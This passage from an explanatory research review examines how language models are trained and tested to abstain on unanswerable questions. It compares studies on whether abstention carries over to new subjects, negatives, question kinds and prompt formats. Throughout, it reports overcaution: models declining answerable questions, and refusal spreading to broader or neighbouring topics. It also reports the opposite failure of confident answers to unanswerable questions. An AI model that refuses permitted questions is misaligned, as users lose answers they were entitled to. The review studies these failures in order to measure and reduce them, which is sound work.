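The edit detector would get a perfect score on a test with only the original page and the version with the hours deleted. Its errors appear only when the test includes the other two pages.

Matched pairs control for many other clues. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* used 800 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. The paragraph's subject, style and length therefore can't reveal the label, though the question's wording still can. Pairs that keep the question and change the passage avoid this problem, but the edit may leave traces. Using both kinds of pair guards against more of the possible shortcuts.

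In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) kept the questions and removed evidence. They took 53 puzzles from a linguistics contest, in which people work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. They made two shorter versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example that the most questions seemed to depend on. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to write "N/A" if they lacked the information to answer.

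The three models abstained on 38 of the 318 attempts at shortened puzzles, but in 15 of those cases they had also abstained on the complete puzzle. Without results on the complete puzzles, a tester might have attributed all 38 abstentions to the missing examples. Claude accounted for 21 of the other 23. These were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so its abstentions barely depended on how important the missing example was.

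A model may also remember information that has been deleted from a puzzle. Gemini's accuracy on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after the researchers removed an example that Gemini had judged essential, possibly because it had seen the published puzzle in training. The deletions also don't always make a puzzle unsolvable. The researchers looked for whole words that appeared only once, but a solver can sometimes work out a missing word from related forms.

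Matched pairs can also test what a model learns from its training examples. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B for ten steps to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt allowed abstention. The only training example was an arithmetic problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. The paper repeated the training with the rate restored and with other solvable problems.

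| Training problem | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Payphone call, rate missing | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone call, rate included | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Another solvable arithmetic problem | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| A solvable algebra problem | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Restoring one sentence removed the whole gain, so the effect didn't come from the payphone story or from training itself. But one of the solvable problems still raised abstention by 14 points, so things other than a missing fact can also encourage abstention.

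Question-only baselines are easy to add to any of these designs. They work best alongside baselines given only the passage or its length, since a low question-only score doesn't rule out clues elsewhere. A weak baseline can also miss clues that the full system finds.

Another control is to test with negatives made by a method not used in training. Ordinary test sets usually lack such negatives. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that its main dataset uses one labeling convention for both training and test data. A high test score therefore can't show whether its probes detect unsupported statements or follow that convention. The probes also reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from a different dataset, which is stronger evidence that they detect unsupported statements.

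Testing on a new dataset doesn't always expose shortcuts, because the new dataset may contain the same ones. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD by their accuracy on other datasets. They compared these rankings with one based on how little the models relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer near words from the question. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the match was 0.09 for Natural Questions and 0.25 for SearchQA. It was 0.70 for SQuAD's own test questions, which made them a better guide to shortcut reliance than either new dataset.

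Štefánik and colleagues suggest that unusual formatting in Natural Questions and SearchQA may distort the results. This might also explain why RoBERTa's scores fell so far on those two datasets after it had learned to treat damaged text as unreliable.

A library could train its desk model on pages with deleted facts, then test it on real questions from its log, paired with unedited pages that staff have checked for answers. It would still need a baseline that sees only the question, because the wording of a reader's question can reveal whether the page answers it.

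## Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects and new kinds of question?

Suppose the library trains its help-desk model to abstain when a page lacks the opening hours a reader wants. All the training questions are about hours, and the developers made the unanswerable ones by deleting lines from pages. Readers will ask about much else, so the developers need to know how far the ability carries over. They can test it in five ways, each further from the training data:

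1. **New items:** the same kind of question about a branch that was not in the training data.
2. **New subjects:** questions about fines or parking, again with lines deleted from the page.
3. **Negatives made another way:** pages that never gave the hours.
4. **Another kind of unanswerability:** a question with a false premise, or one that doesn't specify a branch.
5. **Another prompt format:** a multiple-choice question, or a prompt without the instruction to say "I don't know" that the training prompts contained.

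The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, and many tests change several of these things at once.

A model can appear to pass any of these tests by abstaining more on everything. Jung and Gonen saw signs of this in models that were good at declining questions about invented concepts. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) deals with the problem by comparing methods at the same coverage and tracking what happens to each answer. Suppose the desk gets 60 of 100 questions right. After training it withholds 20 answers, 15 of which would have been wrong. It also corrects four other wrong answers and spoils two right ones. The number of wrong answers is now

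40 − (4 − 2) − 15 = 23,

or 29% of the 80 answers it still gives. Withholding 20 answers at random would have left about 40% wrong. Most studies of transfer don't make this comparison, but their false-abstention figures can often show whether a model became more selective or just more cautious.

### R-Tuning and the claim of a general skill

*R-Tuning* calls abstention a "meta-skill", an ability that doesn't depend on the task. The researchers trained models on half the subjects in ParaRel and MMLU and tested them on the other half. The table gives average precision on the new subjects after ordinary fine-tuning (first number) and after R-Tuning (second).

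| Model | ParaRel | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4 → 69.4 | 26.1 → 24.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1 → 74.6 | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1 → 77.3 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

The largest model gained 10 to 13 points, while the differences for the other two were small, some positive and some negative. A general increase in abstention can't explain the gains, because average precision depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. But average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, so some of the improvement may have come from better answers.

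The researchers also tested three sets of unanswerable questions: one with false premises, one about invented concepts, and the unanswerable part of SelfAware. The 13-billion-parameter model declined 96% to 98% of each set after R-Tuning, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. The sets had no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%, and the high rates may reflect a general tendency to decline rather than transfer to other kinds of unanswerability.

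In later tests, both in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* and by Wei and colleagues, versions of R-Tuning made models decline many questions they could have answered.

### Confidence estimates on new subjects and formats

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues trained models to estimate the chance that an answer is right, and left it to others to decide when to abstain. They had six open models answer questions from 16 datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and fine-tuned the models to predict those marks. They used about 20,000 examples, but 1,000 worked almost as well.

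The training data had almost no social science questions, yet the trained models' confidence estimates were about as good on that subject as on others. Models trained on multiple-choice questions also gave useful estimates for open-ended ones, and vice versa. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder, and a probe that read the unchanged model's activations did not transfer well in that direction. The trained models were also less confident on SelfAware's unanswerable questions than models that were only prompted. Their confidence on the answerable questions still matched how often they were right, so they hadn't simply become less confident about everything.

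The researchers then checked whether the models had only learned which topics cause mistakes. They repeated the training with the same marks but replaced every answer with a wrong one, so only the question could help predict the mark. The resulting model did about as well as the probe but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Recognizing difficult topics therefore explains part of the ability, and checking the answer explains some of the rest.

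Neither of these requires a model to recognize what it has stored. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama did. A library could therefore train one model to check another's answers, but the results are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Later work, such as Damani and colleagues' confidence training and Lavi and colleagues' linear directions, suggests that a ranking of questions carries over to new datasets better than any particular threshold for abstaining.

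### Abstention that spreads to related subjects

A model trained to decline questions about films should also decline questions about documentaries, but it should still answer questions about audiobooks. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT to measure whether abstention carries over in this way. It contains 394 harmless concepts, arranged from broad to narrow.

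For each concept, such as rivers, the researchers made a model decline questions about it. They then measured how often the model also declined questions about narrower concepts, such as the Nile, and about broader or neighboring ones, such as oceans. The models weren't short of knowledge about rivers, so SELECT shows how a learned or instructed refusal spreads and not whether a model notices a gap. These are the shares of questions that Llama 3.1 8B declined, with the last column calculated from the published scores:

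| Method | The concept itself | Narrower concepts | Broader or neighboring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 97% | 73% | 22% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 97% | 84% | 31% |
| Adding a refusal direction to the activations | 98% | 69% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 76% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 70% | 67% | 25% |

The two methods that most often extended abstention to narrower concepts also most often declined questions they should have answered. Some of their apparent generalization is therefore just more abstention on related questions. Fine-tuning was worse for Gemma 2 9B, which declined 41% of the questions about broader or neighboring concepts.

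After fine-tuning, the abstention rate fell by an average of 7% across models from the concept to its subtypes. For methods that don't change the model's weights, it fell by 21% to 26%. Vasisht and colleagues take this as an advantage of fine-tuning, but the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuning data included 20 questions about narrower concepts, while the plain instruction came with no examples.

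### SQuAD 2.0 models and simpler questions

Changing how the negatives are made can cause a much larger failure. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on ACE-whQA, which Fu and colleagues later used for SCENE. The 734 questions in ACE-whQA ask when or where an event in a short text took place. For example, the text might say that a man was arrested for his crimes, and the question asks when. In a harder group, the text also contains a tempting wrong answer, such as the date of something else.

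The researchers also tried first training BERT on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In another version, the model chose only between "contradicts" and "doesn't contradict". The table gives F1, which for unanswerable questions is the share the model declined to answer.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | ACE-whQA, no tempting answer | ACE-whQA, tempting answer | ACE-whQA, answerable |
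|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 78.4 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 62.4 |
| Three-way MNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 71.7 |
| Two-way MNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.1 | 47.2 | 26.0 | 78.1 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 answered most of the easy unanswerable questions, even though the text contained nothing of the right type. People wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to be subtle, and training on them apparently didn't prepare the model for obvious ones.

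Three-way training made the model much better at declining the new unanswerable questions. Its score on answerable questions also rose, so the improvement can't be explained by the model abstaining more on everything. The two-way version scored best on SQuAD 2.0, so a developer who chose a model by that score would have picked the one that was much worse at declining the new unanswerable questions.

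The training can also cause false abstentions. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) added a misleading sentence to passages that still contained the answer. For a question about the body of water to the east, the Colorado River, the added sentence named one to the west. Three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 15% to 21% of the answerable questions.

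When the researchers didn't let these models abstain, they scored 70 to 76 on the altered passages. Models trained without unanswerable questions scored 64 to 71. So the training helped the models resist the misleading sentence, but they often responded to it by abstaining, even though the question had an answer. In SQuAD 2.0, a near match with one wrong detail usually means the question is unanswerable, and the models seem to have learned this as a rule.

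### From questions about dates to other datasets

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on TimeQA, a set of questions about what was true at a given time. One question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the right response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named a husband.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on the easier part of TimeQA and tested them on SQuAD 2.0 and two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU. The evaluation included 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and about 240 from each of the other two. The table shows the number of correct abstentions followed by the number of false ones.

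| Model and training | SQuAD 2.0 | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 193 / 19 | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 |
| 7B, fine-tuning | 1,062 / 330 | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 |
| 1.5B, none | 1,266 / 1,047 | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 |
| 1.5B, fine-tuning | 1,052 / 665 | 43 / 161 | 28 / 133 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 / 4 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 |

Fine-tuning made the larger model abstain on 1,180 more SQuAD 2.0 questions, and 74% of those abstentions were correct. If about half of the questions were unanswerable, as in the standard SQuAD 2.0 test set, random abstentions would have been correct only about half the time. Some ability therefore carried over. On HellaSwag, however, 90 of the 116 extra abstentions were wrong, and the model still missed 86% of the unanswerable questions. The ability may have carried over better to SQuAD 2.0 because, like TimeQA, it provides a passage to read.

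Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the easier questions consistently increased correct abstentions, but on SQuAD 2.0 the smaller model's correct abstentions fell from 1,266 to 1,052. This drop may not have made the model worse, because before fine-tuning it abstained so freely that 45% of its abstentions were false, and fine-tuning reduced this to 39%.

After reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost never abstained on any of the three datasets, although on the easier part of TimeQA it was better at abstaining than the fine-tuned model. The reward may be partly responsible. An exactly right answer earned 2, while a correct abstention earned 1. If a question has probability u of being unanswerable, and the model has probability p of answering it exactly right otherwise, answering pays more when

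2(1 − u)p > u.

A model should then answer even when there is up to a 64% chance that the question has no answer, provided it is 90% sure of its answer if one exists. The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also mattered. At 12.4%, the model rarely abstained, and at 50% it always did.

### The six scenarios of AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, shows how much abstention varies with the kind of question. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which fall into six scenarios:

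- nobody knows the answer
- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Some questions lack a detail needed to answer them, such as one that asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers made some of these questions by cutting mathematics and science problems down to their final question.

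The 20 models tested were all from 2025 or earlier. They declined almost all the unanswerable questions in one dataset of unknowable questions, but almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. No model was best on every dataset, and increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. Doing well on one kind of unanswerable question is therefore a poor predictor of doing well on others.

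Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased abstention in most scenarios, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it when the context lacked a detail. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention overall.

#### The effect of reasoning training

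Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They did worse even in mathematics, the focus of much of that training. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, so in some cases they seem to have noticed the problem without acting on it. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in the share of abstentions that were false. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

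Li and Gu give some reason to think the problem is shallower, at least in one newer model. They trained Qwen3-4B on a single unanswerable problem, and it then declined far more unanswerable questions, with few false abstentions. One problem can't have taught the model much about reasoning, so the training probably made it more likely to abstain when it was already uncertain.

Ren and colleagues compared defective questions with questions that fall outside a model's own knowledge, and found that newer models can still handle one kind better than the other.

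#### How reliable are the abstention counts?

AbstentionBench uses a small language model to judge whether each response is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, while *TIAR* reports 82.3%. The judge's instructions, which Li and Gu reproduce, include the correct label for each question, which could bias it toward counting a vague reply as an abstention when abstaining was correct. In a separate study, Moon found that two ways of counting gave abstention rates of 20% and 1% for the same model. Small differences between models on such tests therefore mean little.

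### When the instruction disappears

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models on trivia, math and questions that need long answers. A quarter of the math problems were unanswerable. For short questions, a right answer received 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, with a penalty of 0.2 for a response in the wrong format.

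Qwen3-4B improved on several tests. In one version of the training, the share of SelfAware's unanswerable questions that it handled correctly rose from 54% to 97%, though the test again left out the answerable ones. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 71% to 13% of all questions. Abstaining more on all questions could explain that drop, because the original model got only 2.7% right and so had few correct answers to lose. The TriviaQA results are more convincing because wrong answers fell from 66% to 29% while right ones rose from 34% to 45%, although the model had trained on other questions from the same dataset.

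The researchers then tested whether abstention depended on the prompt. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The interpretation of this result depends on how Wang and colleagues rewarded refusals in the half without the instruction. They give one reward rule for short questions but don't state whether it applied to both halves. If it did, refusing an unanswerable question earned a higher reward than a wrong answer in either half, and the model failed to learn this without the instruction. This may be because it never refused without the instruction, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes gives. If the half without the instruction rewarded only answers, the model was trained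 to refuse only when the prompt asked for it, and it learned to do so.

Moon reports a related failure in which a trained model stopped abstaining after one line was added to its prompt. Moon trained only one model with one recipe, so this doesn't show that the problem is general. Both results are still a good reason for the library to test its desk with the exact prompt readers will use, and to repeat the test whenever someone edits that prompt.

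Kapoor and colleagues' confidence estimates were much less affected by a change of format. But their method always involves asking the model directly whether an answer is right, whereas a model at a desk without an instruction has to consider abstaining unprompted.

### The results on one scale

The table groups the main results by the most distant change each experiment tested. Four of the results come from earlier experiments: Patidar and colleagues' database deletions, Lavi and colleagues' linear directions, Shi and colleagues' training on unanswerable mathematics, and Cheang and colleagues' training on different types of error.

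| Change | Result | Did abstention carry over? | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Li and Gu, one training problem | Yes, 47% → 86% | 0% → 3% |
| New items | Patidar and colleagues, new deletions | Partly, 79% on familiar deletions and 62% on new ones | Not measured separately for new deletions |
| New subjects | *R-Tuning*, other half of the subjects | Clearly only for the largest model | Can't explain the gain |
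| New subjects | Vasisht and colleagues, subtypes | Mostly | 21% to 31% of related questions for Llama |
| New negatives | Sulem and colleagues | Poorly, 78% → 21% to 28% | Answerable score also fell |
| New negatives | Lavi and colleagues | Mostly, with a new cutoff | Included in the overall score |
| New negatives | Zhou and colleagues, 7B on SQuAD 2.0 | Partly, 13% → 69% | 19 → 330 |
| Another kind | *R-Tuning*, three unanswerable sets | Apparently, 96% to 98% | Not tested |
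| Another kind | Shi and colleagues, mathematics to SelfAware | Apparently, up to 99% | Not tested |
| Another kind | Kirichenko and colleagues, Tülu 3 | In most scenarios, but worse for missing details | Precision generally high |
| Another kind | Cheang and colleagues, guesses to confident errors | No, 82% on guesses and 28% on confident errors | 30% |
| Another format | Kapoor and colleagues, multiple choice and open-ended | Mostly | Measured ranking and calibration instead |
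| Another format | Zhou and colleagues, 7B on HellaSwag | Barely, 3% → 14% | 44 → 134 |
| Another format | Wang and colleagues, no instruction | No, 0% | Not reported |
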